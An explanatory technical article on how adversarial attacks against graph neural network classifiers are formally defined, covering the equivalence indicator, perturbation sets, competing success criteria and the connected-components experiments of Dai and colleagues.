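# How adversarial attacks on graph neural network classifiers are defined

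## Graph classifiers and why an edited graph is hard to judge by eye

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph (a set of objects and the links between them) as input. A classifier of this kind assigns a class either to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, or to single objects in it, such as whether an account belongs to a fraudster. An adversarial attack edits the graph, usually by adding or deleting a few links, so that the predicted class changes but the correct class does not.

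Research on adversarial attacks against graph classifiers began with two papers in 2018. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann attacked models that classify single objects in a graph, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, and Dai, Li and colleagues also attacked models that classify whole graphs, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Dai and colleagues use credit scoring as a motivating example. A model may learn that people connected to many high-credit users tend to have high credit, and a criminal can exploit this by befriending such users on Facebook or LinkedIn, which takes almost no money or effort.

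The criminal is no more creditworthy after the friend requests than before, so if the score goes up, the model has made a mistake. This is easy to judge because we know the true label from the story. The true label is the correct class, as opposed to the class the model predicts. Usually we have only the graphs from before and after the edit, and somebody has to decide whether the true label is still the same.

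### A graph of five papers

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of nodes, called edges. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. For example, five papers P, Q, R, S and T could have the edges P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T, if we ignore which paper does the citing.

The degree of a node is the number of its edges, so R has degree 3 and T has degree 1. Distance between nodes is a count of hops, the number of edges on the shortest path: S is two hops from P, and T is three. The adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table, with a row and a column for every node, a 1 where an edge joins the pair and a 0 elsewhere:

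$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows represent nodes P through T, and the entries in each row add up to that node's degree. Adding or deleting an edge flips one entry and its mirror image across the diagonal.

Nodes usually also have features, which are numbers describing the object each node represents. For a paper, each feature might be 1 if a particular word from a fixed list occurs in the paper and 0 if not. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's features.

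Real graphs have the same parts but are much bigger. Cora, a citation graph common in this literature, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, according to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). Each paper has 1,433 features. In the usual set-up, which *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) follows, the model trains on the topics of 140 papers and then sorts the others into the same seven topics.

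### Message passing and its reach

Nearly all graph neural networks work by message passing, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes as a loop. Each node's vector starts as the node's features. In each round, or layer, the network computes a message for every edge from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, combines the messages arriving at each node (by sum, mean or maximum, since neighbours have no natural order), and uses the result to update that node's vector.

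In the simplest version, each round replaces a node's number with the plain average of its own number and its neighbours'. Suppose the only feature is whether the word "genome" occurs, and only paper T contains it, so T starts at 1 and the other papers at 0. After one round, S is at 1/3 and T is at 1/2. After two rounds, R is at 1/12 and P is still at 0. T's word first affects P in the third round, when P's value becomes 1/36.

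So a two-layer network cannot use the contents of T when it classifies P. The nodes within reach make up P's receptive field, and with two layers the field ends at two hops. The formula for the graph convolutional network (GCN), the main model that Zügner and colleagues attack, has the same limit built in:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\sigma\left(\hat{A} X W^{(1)}\right) W^{(2)}\right)$$

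Here $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node keeps part of its own vector, and with its entries rescaled by degree. Training fits the weights $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$. The function $\sigma$ usually sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final numbers into a probability for each class at each node. Every multiplication by $\hat{A}$ carries information one hop, and $\hat{A}$ occurs twice. (There is a small leak. The rescaling uses the degrees at both ends of an edge, so deleting S–T changes the weight on S's features and can nudge the output for P. T's own features still do not get through.)

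More layers would extend the reach, but repeated averaging pulls all the vectors towards a common value, until the classifier can barely tell nodes apart. Bahi reports that most successful models use only two to four layers.

This means an attacker can have a large effect with a small edit. Adding the single edge P–T to the example moves T from three hops away from P to one. After two rounds of averaging, P's value is then 7/48, or about 0.15, instead of 0.

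### One label per graph or one per node

In graph classification, every example is a separate graph with one label. Dai and colleagues give the example of drug molecules labeled by function. The network pools the vectors of all the nodes into one, for instance by adding them, and classifies the result. At test time, it classifies molecules that were not in the training set.

Node classification normally involves one large shared graph, such as Cora, in which every node has its own label. The attacker picks a target node whose predicted class they want to change. Because edges connect the nodes, the attacker can manipulate either the target itself, which Zügner and colleagues call a direct attack, or other nodes under the attacker's control, which they call an influencer attack. In the five-paper graph, deleting R–S can change a two-layer network's prediction for P even though P keeps all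 its edges. The deletion can also change the predictions for the other four papers, even if the attacker only wants to change P's.

Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the graph given to a trained model but leaves the model unchanged. A poisoning attack edits the data before training, so the model learns from a corrupted graph. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists the two as separate classes. Zügner and colleagues point out that they are harder to separate in node classification, where the test nodes are usually in the graph during training.

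### What a glance settles for an image

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixel values very slightly, and the classifier gives a different answer. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system took for speed-limit signs. Anyone who compares the original and altered pictures can see that the change is inconspicuous and that the true label is still "stop sign".

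*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that graphs are difficult to inspect by hand, so it is unclear whether the edits that researchers study always preserve the true label. Zügner and colleagues had already given two reasons why unnoticeable changes are harder to define on graphs than on images: graph structure is discrete, and large graphs are not suited to visual inspection.

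The first difficulty is that graphs are discrete. An attacker can shrink a change to a pixel until it is a single step of brightness that nobody can see. An edge is either there or not, so the smallest possible edit is one whole edge. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, and each pair gives a different one-edge edit. These edits are all the same size if size means the number of edges changed, but their effects differ widely, as the edge P–T showed. In the survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) list the meaning of "imperceptible" on a graph among the matters that still need study.

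In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how soon people lose track of a drawn graph as it grows. They showed 22 people with a computer science background 42 drawings of graphs with 25 to 175 nodes, and asked them to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes on it. With six edges per node, participants failed in more than half of the trials once the graph had 50 or more nodes. With two edges per node, this happened above 100 nodes. Measures of mental effort such as brain activity rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up.

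Cora also has about two edges per node, and it has 27 times as many nodes as the graphs on which people began to fail at finding paths. The comparison is imperfect because finding a path differs from spotting an edit, and the participants could not filter or zoom. But message-passing networks work hop by hop, so someone who cannot trace a short path in a drawing is poorly placed to judge the effect of an added edge.

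People may overlook changed edges even in small drawings. In *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2017), people judged how alike small graphs with arrowed edges looked, and the edges had no influence on their judgement. The drawings they grouped together shared the number of levels and the number of nodes on each level, but had quite different edges. An attacker who rewires edges and leaves the nodes in place is therefore changing what these viewers ignored. People can look for differences deliberately, but *Learning Human Detected Differences in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2024) describes this as slow and mentally demanding, which is a reason to keep the graphs in such studies small.

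A computer given both versions of a graph can easily list every changed edge, but that list does not show whether the true label changed. People can recognize a stop sign in a picture, but they cannot tell from a drawing of Cora what any paper is about without reading it. Researchers therefore have to write down a rule for when an edited graph still counts as the same. Dai and colleagues include such a rule in their definition of an attack, as a function called the equivalence indicator.

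### Most nodes have few edges

Most nodes have very few edges, so a rule that a few edges out of thousands cannot matter often fails for a single node, even though it sounds right for the graph as a whole. The degrees below come from *Fast online node labeling with graph subsampling* (2025), which uses a slightly smaller version of Cora with 2,485 papers. The last column is one divided by the median degree.

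| Graph | Median degree | Mean degree | Largest degree | One edge as a share of the median node's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1 | 5.3 | 28,754 | 100% |
| Citeseer | 2 | 3.5 | 99 | 50% |
| PubMed | 2 | 4.5 | 171 | 50% |
| Cora | 3 | 4.1 | 168 | 33% |
| DBLP | 4 | 6.6 | 343 | 25% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 6 | 13.7 | 13,161 | 17% |
| Facebook artist pages | 13 | 32.4 | 1,469 | 8% |
| BlogCatalog | 21 | 64.8 | 3,992 | 5% |

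The means are misleading because a few hubs pull them up. In the YouTube graph, the average node has about five edges but the median node has one, so a single deletion can leave a typical node with no neighbours, while the largest hub would lose only one of its 28,754 edges. The Facebook and BlogCatalog graphs are exceptions, and the argument from low degree is weaker for them. The citation graphs used as standard tests are near the top of the table. *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction* (2025) finds the same skewed pattern in Cora and CiteSeer, and notes that earlier studies found graph neural networks to be more accurate on high-degree nodes. Those findings imply that low-degree nodes, which are the easiest to rewire, are also the ones the networks classify least accurately.

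By contrast, a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so no single pixel makes up a third of the classifier's input.

The last column of the table overstates the case somewhat, because a paper with three links also has its 1,433 features, and its neighbours have other neighbours. Losing a link hardly matters if the paper's words already reveal its topic, but otherwise the links are most of the evidence. Gosch and colleagues find that a handful of edits can often change a node's most likely class on artificial graphs, and low degree is central to their explanation. A limit that looks strict relative to the whole graph still lets an attacker cut many nodes off from all their original neighbours, which takes three deletions for the median paper in Cora.

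## The attacker's optimisation problem and the equivalence indicator

Dai and colleagues write an attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a trained classifier and one example, and looks for an edited graph that solves

$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde G,c)\neq y\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde G=a\big(f,(G,c,y)\big),\qquad \mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=1$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $\tilde G$ is the edited graph and $c$ is the target node. The classifier $f$ predicts the class $f(\tilde G,c)$ for that node in the edited graph, and $y$ is the node's true label in the original graph. If the classifier labels whole graphs, there is no target node and $c$ drops out. The bold $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack method $a$ takes the classifier and the example and returns an edited graph. (Dai and colleagues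 call it $g$, but later papers use that letter for a reference classifier.) The equivalence indicator $\mathcal{I}$ returns 1 if the two graphs have the same meaning for the task and 0 otherwise.

The objective can only be 0 or 1, so the question is whether any graph passes the indicator and gets a prediction other than $y$. Any wrong class will do, and an attack that changes one edge scores no higher than an attack that changes ten. If we want attacks to be small, hard to notice, or certain to preserve the true label, the indicator has to enforce that. Dai and colleagues offer two versions of the indicator, one based on a gold-standard classifier and the other on limits to the number and location of edits.

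### The problem without the constraint

Suppose the task is to count the connected pieces of a graph, one of the tasks Dai and colleagues use. The five-paper graph with edges P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T has one piece, so $y=1$. Deleting R–S leaves P, Q and R in one piece and S and T in another. A classifier that counts perfectly now outputs 2, which differs from $y$, so the objective reaches its maximum and the attack counts as a success even though the classifier is correct.

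Without the constraint, the same attack works against every classifier except those that give every graph the same answer. The attacker simply replaces $G$ with any graph that $f$ does not put in class $y$. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the corresponding result for learning, which is that the classifier with the lowest risk is a constant function if the attacker may change the whole input and success means departing from the original label. The unconstrained problem is therefore useless as a test of $f$.

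### Indicators and perturbation sets

Many papers use a perturbation set instead of an indicator. This is the set of all edited graphs that the attacker may produce from a given graph, and Gosch and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{B}$. The two carry the same information, and it takes one line to convert each into the other:

$$\mathcal{B}(G,c)=\{\tilde G:\ \mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=1\},\qquad \mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde G\in\mathcal{B}(G,c)\big]$$

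Five nodes form ten pairs, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible graphs on them. For a fixed $G$ and $c$, the indicator assigns a one or a zero to each graph, and the perturbation set contains the graphs assigned a one. If the rule allows at most one changed edge, the set has 11 members, including the unedited graph. If it allows at most two, the set has 56. On Cora, the same rules allow about 3.7 million and 6.7 trillion graphs. Listing trillions of graphs is impractical, so an attack has to test candidate graphs against the rule or build the rule into its search.

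Some of these rules do not define an equivalence in the strict sense, which requires that if $G$ is equivalent to $G'$, and $G'$ to $G''$, then $G$ is equivalent to $G''$. "Has the same true label" meets this requirement, but "differs by at most one edge" does not, and a long enough chain of single-edge edits can turn any graph into any other on the same nodes. A step-by-step attack must therefore compare each new graph with the original, not with the previous graph.

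Dai and colleagues enforce the rule by rejecting invalid edits. Their simplest attack, RandSampling, draws random edge changes and accepts only those that satisfy the indicator. Their gradient-based attack picks the edges with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's loss, subject to $\mathcal{I}=1$. They also point out that the classifier could ignore an invalid edit. That is plausible for a social network, where the operator sees each new link arrive, but less so for a molecule that someone submits in its final form.

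Rejecting edits one at a time can exclude graphs that the equivalence indicator allows. Suppose a graph has two connected components and the attacker must keep that number unchanged. Moving a node with a single edge from one component to the other takes one deletion and one addition. Deleting first leaves three components, and adding first leaves one. Both intermediate graphs fail the test even though the final graph passes, so no sequence of accepted single edits can move the node. An attack that filters edits this way may therefore find no adversarial graph even when an allowed one exists.

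### Three criteria of success

The objective above compares the new prediction with the original true label. Other papers compare it with something else, often without pointing this out. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the existing definitions into three by this comparison. Let $\tilde y$ be the true label of the edited graph. An attack succeeds under the "corrupted instance" criterion if $f(\tilde G)\neq y$, under "prediction change" if $f(\tilde G)\neq f(G)$, and under "error region" if $f(\tilde G)\neq\tilde y$.

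The table applies all three to the piece-counting task on the five-paper graph. Deleting P–Q leaves the graph in one piece, and deleting R–S splits it in two.

| Edit | True label | Prediction | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete P–Q | 1, stays 1 | 1, then 2 | success | success | success |
| Delete P–Q | 1, stays 1 | 2, then 2 | success | no | success |
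| Delete R–S | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 | success | success | no |
| Delete R–S | 1, then 2 | 1, then 1 | no | no | success |
| Delete R–S | 1, then 2 | 2, then 2 | success | no | no |

The third and fourth rows matter most. In both, the edit is the same and the classifier was right about the original graph. Correctly changing the answer to 2 is a successful attack under the first two criteria, while wrongly keeping it at 1 is a successful attack only under the error-region criterion.

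All three criteria agree when two conditions hold. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that the classifier was right about the original graph. Then $f(G)=y$, so prediction change is the same as corrupted instance. The second, which they call truth proximity, is that the edit does not alter the true label. Then $y=\tilde y$, so corrupted instance is the same as error region.

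In Dai and colleagues' problem, the equivalence indicator is meant to ensure truth proximity, but the formula does not require initial correctness, meaning that $f$ classifies the original example correctly. If $f$ already misclassifies the example, the unedited graph counts as a successful attack, so an attack success rate computed directly from the formula includes the classifier's ordinary errors.

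No attack on a perfect classifier can succeed under the error-region criterion, but the classifier can appear very vulnerable under the other two. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues show this in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) with parity functions on strings of bits, where flipping one relevant bit always switches the correct answer. The entries above the diagonal of an adjacency matrix are also a string of bits, so the example carries over to graphs. If the task is to determine whether the number of edges is odd or even, every one-edge edit changes the true label, and a perfect classifier has an attack rate of 100% under the corrupted-instance criterion.

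Measuring robustness by prediction change can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1, and calculate how many bits an attacker must flip on average when the inputs are random. Suppose the classifier's list has 20 bits and the true rule's list has only two of them. By their formulas, the attacker needs on average about ten flips to change the prediction, but at most three to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker can usually make "yes" the correct answer by setting the two bits on the true rule's list to 1, while the classifier still outputs "no". The classifier ignores changes it should respond to, a failure that Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness.

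Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region criterion for these reasons, as do Gourdeau and colleagues, but it requires the true label of every edited input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes this criterion as typically not measurable and adopts the corrupted-instance criterion, which needs only the label already in the dataset. The true label of an edited input can sometimes be determined, however. For example, in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attack models that solve problems such as finding the shortest round trip, and use only edits for which they can work out the new correct answer.

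The error-region criterion also counts as attacks some errors that an attacker would have little reason to cause. For example, if a borrower's new links are evidence that they really have become a good risk, but their credit score stays low, the model is wrong in a way that doesn't help a fraudster. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives a narrower definition that excludes such cases. The classifier must be right before the edit, its prediction must change after the edit, and a reference classifier (human vision, for images) must give the same label before and after. Gosch and colleagues apply the same three conditions to nodes. The condition on the reference classifier is Dai and colleagues' equivalence indicator, with the reference classifier's label used in place of the true label.

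Suggala and colleagues also identify when this condition is unnecessary. If, for almost every input, no edit within the budget changes the label given by the best possible classifier, the condition never excludes anything. Otherwise, they show, training against the unconstrained attack can lead to a classifier that is less accurate than the best possible one. The assumption of unchanged labels is reasonable for tiny pixel changes to images, but much harder to believe for a paper with three citation links when the attacker may change three edges.

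### Two ways an indicator can fail

An indicator can err by returning 1 for a graph whose true label has changed (a false admission) or 0 for a graph whose true label is unchanged (a false exclusion).

The attacker needs only one graph in the perturbation set that fools the classifier. If the attacker searches the whole set, wrongly admitting graphs can therefore raise the reported attack rate but never lower it, and wrongly excluding graphs can lower it but never raise it.

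For example, suppose researchers attack 100 correctly classified nodes and change the prediction for 30. For 12 of the 30, the only edits that work also change the true label. The other 18 are real failures, so the reported attack rate of 30% should have been 18%. Now suppose nine other nodes have edits that would fool the classifier without changing the true label, but the indicator excludes all of those edits. A perfect indicator would have given a rate of 27%. The reported 30% is close to this only because the 12 nodes counted wrongly nearly offset the nine that were missed.

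When the indicator falsely admits a graph whose true label has changed, a classifier is penalised if it changes its prediction to match, but not if it wrongly keeps the old one. False admissions therefore penalise a classifier more the better it tracks the true label, and can make the worse of two models score higher. A false exclusion matters only if the classifier would have misclassified the excluded graph.

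Sometimes no edit limit avoids both errors. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) explain why in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*. Renumbering a graph's nodes leaves it the same graph but may change many entries of its adjacency matrix. In the five-paper graph, swapping the places of P and T changes six edges and leaves the graph in one piece. Deleting R–S changes one edge and the true label. A limit of five edges excludes the harmless swap but admits the deletion, and any limit high enough to admit the swap also admits the deletion.

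Schuchardt and colleagues handle renumbering by aligning the two graphs as closely as possible before counting edits. For most graph neural networks, excluding renumbered graphs does no harm, because the networks' outputs do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. But excluding other large edits can matter, because adding all five missing edges to the example also leaves it connected, and a network could well misclassify that graph.

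Researchers who attack models for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) rarely check for either error. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only six explicitly considered whether the edited example kept its meaning. The review also describes an argument that the meaning need not be kept, because a feasible example that achieves the adversary's objective is a real threat even if its true label has changed. This is a fair point about security, since a bank cares about losing money however it happens, but an attack rate that counts such examples no longer measures how often the classifier is wrong.

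### How later papers restate the indicator

The survey by Sun and colleagues replaces the indicator with a perturbation set $\Phi(G)$ and requires every graph in it to satisfy $\mathcal{Q}(\tilde G,G)<\epsilon$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a distance between graphs and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance. The distance could be based on shared neighbours, for example, or on a standard similarity score. The formula doesn't connect $\mathcal{Q}$ to the true label, although Sun and colleagues say that the right choice of distance will depend on the task. They also note that few of the candidate distances have been studied much in the context of attacks.

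*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for detecting malicious edges, keeps the symbol $\mathcal{I}$ but changes its meaning to whether a small modification is "reasonable". This criterion may vary from attack to attack. One attack may add a single edge, another up to 5% of the number of edges in the graph. The paper summarizes Dai and colleagues' indicator as permission to add or delete one edge, and omits the version with a gold-standard classifier.

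Xu and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues in some of their attacks, also replace the yes-or-no objective with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. This helps the search because the loss rises gradually as the classifier becomes less sure of the true label, whereas the original objective stays at 0 until the prediction flips. But when an attack adds up the loss over many nodes, the two objectives can lead to different graphs. With two classes, lowering $p_y$ from 0.6 to 0.4 flips a prediction and adds about 0.4 to the loss, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 on a node that is already misclassified adds about 4.6 without changing the prediction.

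*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks and defences on equal terms in more than 453,000 experiments. It limits the total number of changed edges and feature values to a budget $\Delta$. It attacks only nodes that the model classifies correctly, which ensures initial correctness, and counts an attack as successful when the prediction flips. No step checks the true label of the edited graph, so truth proximity depends entirely on the budget.

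With a budget of one edit on Cora, six published attacks made a standard graph convolutional network misclassify between 26% and 32% of the target nodes at test time. These rates also depend on which nodes the researchers attack. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual selection may inflate reported rates by including too few high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack. Their 50 targets therefore always include the ten correctly classified nodes with the most edges. They also include the ten with the fewest edges, for which a single edit can replace much of the evidence about the true label.

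## Explicit semantics with a gold-standard classifier

Dai and colleagues' first version of the equivalence indicator assumes that a perfect classifier for the task already exists. They call it the gold-standard classifier and write it $f^*$. It returns the true label of any graph, including edited graphs that no dataset contains, and the indicator compares its answers before and after the edit:

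$$\mathcal{I}(G,\tilde G,c)=\mathbf{1}\big[f^*(G,c)=f^*(\tilde G,c)\big]$$

Dai and colleagues call this rule explicit semantics. Its formula does not measure how much the graph changed. If the task is to count connected components (the separate pieces of a graph), a chain through 45 nodes is equivalent to a graph with all 990 possible edges between those nodes, because both have one component.

Having the same gold-standard label is an equivalence relation, unlike being within a limited number of edits. Every graph has the same label as itself (reflexive), the order of the two graphs does not matter (symmetric), and if one graph has the same label as a second, and the second has the same label as a third, then the first and third also have the same label (transitive). The gold-standard classifier therefore divides all graphs into separate groups, one for each label, and a graph's perturbation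 set is its whole group.

As long as $f^*$ is always right, the indicator produces no false admissions and no false exclusions. The corrupted-instance and error-region criteria therefore agree.

### All the one-edge edits to a pair of trees

Suppose a graph has two components, both trees (connected graphs without cycles), with 20 and 25 nodes. A tree has one fewer edge than nodes, so this graph has 19 + 24 = 43 edges. Its 45 nodes form 990 pairs, which leaves 947 places to add an edge. Of these, (190 − 19) + (300 − 24) = 447 are inside a component, and the other 20 × 25 = 500 would join the two components. Deleting any existing edge splits a tree in two.

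The last column of the table shows the output of a crude classifier that subtracts the number of edges from the number of nodes. It counts separate trees correctly because each tree adds one to the result.

| One-edge edit | Number of edits | True label afterwards | Indicator | Nodes minus edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an edge inside a component | 447 | 2 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Add an edge between components | 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 (right) |
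| Delete an edge | 43 | 3 | 0 | 3 (right) |

The crude classifier is right about the original graph and wrong after every edit that explicit semantics allows, so the attack exposes a real flaw. A rule that one edge never changes the label would count all 990 edits as successful attacks, including 543 for which the classifier's new answer is correct. The rule would count those 543 edits as failures even for a perfect classifier.

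Once the graph has a cycle, some deletions keep the label. Suppose the attacker adds an edge between two nodes of the same tree that are four hops apart. The new edge and the four edges of the old path form a ring of five. Deleting any one of the five leaves its endpoints connected through the other four, so the number of components stays at two. Deleting any of the other 39 edges still splits a component and changes the label. Of the 990 possible next edits, 451 now keep the label: 446 additions and five deletions. In general, deleting an edge preserves the number of components exactly when the edge is on a cycle.

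### The experiment on random graphs

Dai and colleagues tested their attacks on this task because $f^*$ is easy to compute exactly in one pass over the graph. The algorithm starts at any node, follows edges until there are no new nodes to reach, and counts one component. It then restarts from an unvisited node and repeats until none are left.

Their dataset has 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three components. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) later reran part of the experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* and described the data in more detail. The generator makes each component separately by linking random pairs of nodes, and adds edges if the result is not connected. Every node has the same feature, the number 1, so the classifier can use only the graph's structure.

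The model under attack is structure2vec, a message-passing network that combines the vectors of all nodes into one vector for the graph. Dai and colleagues trained versions with two to five rounds of message passing, a number they call $K$. These are the accuracies on 1,500 test graphs, for graphs of 40–50 nodes and $K=4$:

| Attack | What the attacker uses from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
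| None | – | 97.53% |
| Random edits | nothing | 82.80% |
| GradArgmax | gradients | 70.53% |
| RL-S2V | predicted labels | 58.73% |
| Genetic algorithm | confidence in each label | 53.70% |

RL-S2V learns by trial and error which edges to change. In each attempt, it makes a fixed number of edits to a graph and receives a reward of 1 if the model's final prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. From many attempts it learns a Q-function, which estimates the final reward of each possible edit. Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. For a graph with 45 nodes, this takes about 90 scores instead of 990. The attacker trains one Q-function, itself a graph neural network, for all graphs together, so it can propose edits to graphs it has never seen.

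Dai and colleagues tested this on 150 new graphs without letting the attacker query the model. At the same size and $K$, accuracy fell from 98.67% to 58.00% under RL-S2V and to 86.00% under random edits. They infer that some of the model's mistakes are consistent, since edits learned on one set of graphs also work on another.

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 edited graphs and runs for ten rounds. In each round, it selects the graphs that most increase the model's loss, mixes their edits and alters some at random. GradArgmax does worse than both methods even though it has the most access to the model. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because combining all the node vectors spreads the gradient over the whole graph, so most edges look about equally promising.

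The comparison with random edits is not entirely fair because, according to Wan and colleagues, that baseline queries the model with only one randomly edited graph. On the smallest graphs (15–20 nodes), random search became a very strong baseline when they allowed it up to 400 queries per graph. A graph of 20 nodes has only 190 possible one-edge edits, so 400 random tries cover most of them. Much of the gap between 82.80% and 53.70% may therefore come from the number of attempts rather than how well the attacker chooses them.

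### How many edits the attackers had

Neither the paper nor the README that Dai and colleagues published with their code gives an edit limit for this experiment, but the limit was probably one edit. The best evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who allowed one added or deleted edge "to adapt to the settings" of the original and got an accuracy for RL-S2V similar to the one Dai and colleagues had reported. The failures that Dai and colleagues describe also involve a single added edge.

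If so, the edited graph had to have the same number of components as the original and differ from it by only one edge. For the pair of trees, this leaves 447 edited graphs. Wan and colleagues discard any edit that changes the number of components before they query the model, so none of their successful attacks depends on a changed label.

A limit of one edit also makes the random baseline informative. Random edits lowered accuracy from 97.53% on unedited graphs to 82.80%, so about one harmless edit in seven made the model misclassify a graph it had classified correctly.

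### What the failures had in common

Dai and colleagues inspected three graphs on which RL-S2V had fooled the model with $K=4$. The graphs' true labels were 1, 2 and 3, but the model predicted 2, 1 and 2, respectively.

In the graphs with two and three components, the attacker connected nodes that were four hops apart. They were already in the same component, so the new edge closed a ring and left the number of components unchanged. Four rounds of message passing should be able to carry information over four hops, but the model's answer was one too low both times. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model had not captured the 4-hop information efficiently.

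This explanation fits the graph with one component less well. The new edge connected nodes only two hops apart, well within the model's reach, but the model predicted two components. Adding an edge can merge components but never create one, so the correct count was still one.

Three graphs provide little evidence about a model's reach, but the results for different values of $K$ are a larger test. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the genetic attack.

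| Nodes | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 93.20% → 39.87% | 98.20% → 39.07% | 98.87% → 65.33% | 99.07% → 85.87% |
| 40–50 | 92.60% → 59.53% | 96.20% → 55.67% | 97.53% → 53.70% | 97.93% → 42.48% |
| 90–100 | 94.60% → 65.47% | 97.47% → 63.20% | 98.73% → 61.60% | 98.20% → 61.13% |

On the smallest graphs, going from three rounds to five barely changes ordinary accuracy but raises accuracy under attack from 39% to 86%. We would expect this if short reach were the problem. But on graphs of 40–50 nodes, more rounds make the model easier to attack, and on the largest graphs they make little difference. So short reach is at most part of the explanation.

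Wan and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the model may have seen too few rings in training because they are uncommon in the original random graphs. In their rerun, successful attacks added edges more often than they deleted them, and the new edges often formed rings. The indicator probably contributes to this pattern too. In a graph that is nearly a tree, most edits that keep the label add an edge that closes a ring, as all 447 did in the example above.

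Another possibility is that the model learned something close to "nodes minus edges". This shortcut would work well on graphs with few rings, but its answer would be one too low whenever the attacker closes a ring, which matches two of the three inspected failures. It can't explain the third, where the answer was too high. Neither paper tests for this shortcut, but a test would be easy because $f^*$ can label any number of new graphs with rings.

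### Attacks without an edit limit

The formula for explicit semantics has no edit limit, so suppose the attacker has none. The perturbation set of $G$ is then every graph with label $y$, and the attack succeeds exactly when

$$\text{there is a graph } H \text{ with } f^*(H)=y \text{ and } f(H)\neq y$$

The original graph now matters only through its label. The attack is a search for any misclassified member of the class, and the same $H$ works against every graph in that class. With a perfect attacker, the success rate for each class is either 0% or 100%, so a model that misclassifies one graph in a billion gets the same score as a model that is always wrong.

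For structure2vec, we can show that such errors exist without running an attack. One example uses three graphs of 45 nodes each: one ring of 45, a ring of 20 with a ring of 25, and three rings of 15. Every node has the feature 1 and exactly two neighbours, so structure2vec computes the same vector for every node in each round and the same combined vector for all three graphs. It therefore has to give them the same label, but the true labels are 1, 2 and 3, so it is wrong about at least two of them, however well it was trained.

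An attacker without an edit limit could then defeat the model on every 45-node graph in at least two of the three classes. The same argument applies to every graph size in the experiment, so accuracy would fall to about a third or less. The lowest accuracy Dai and colleagues report is 39.07%.

Rejecting every edit that changes the label would not prevent this. To turn the two trees into two rings, the attacker first adds the missing edges of each ring, all within existing components, and then deletes the tree edges that are not part of a ring. This takes at most 88 edits, and the graph has two components throughout.

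Local queries are a close parallel in learning theory. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) studies learners that can request counterexamples. A learner uses a local query to check whether a proposed classifier makes an error within a certain distance of a given input. If that distance is large enough to cover every possible input, the local query becomes an ordinary equivalence query, which checks for an error anywhere.

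Some image researchers deliberately use the unlimited version. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image for which the classifier's prediction differs from an oracle's label. The oracle is human judgement and plays the role of $f^*$. They argue that an attacker could make a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one, and that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat.

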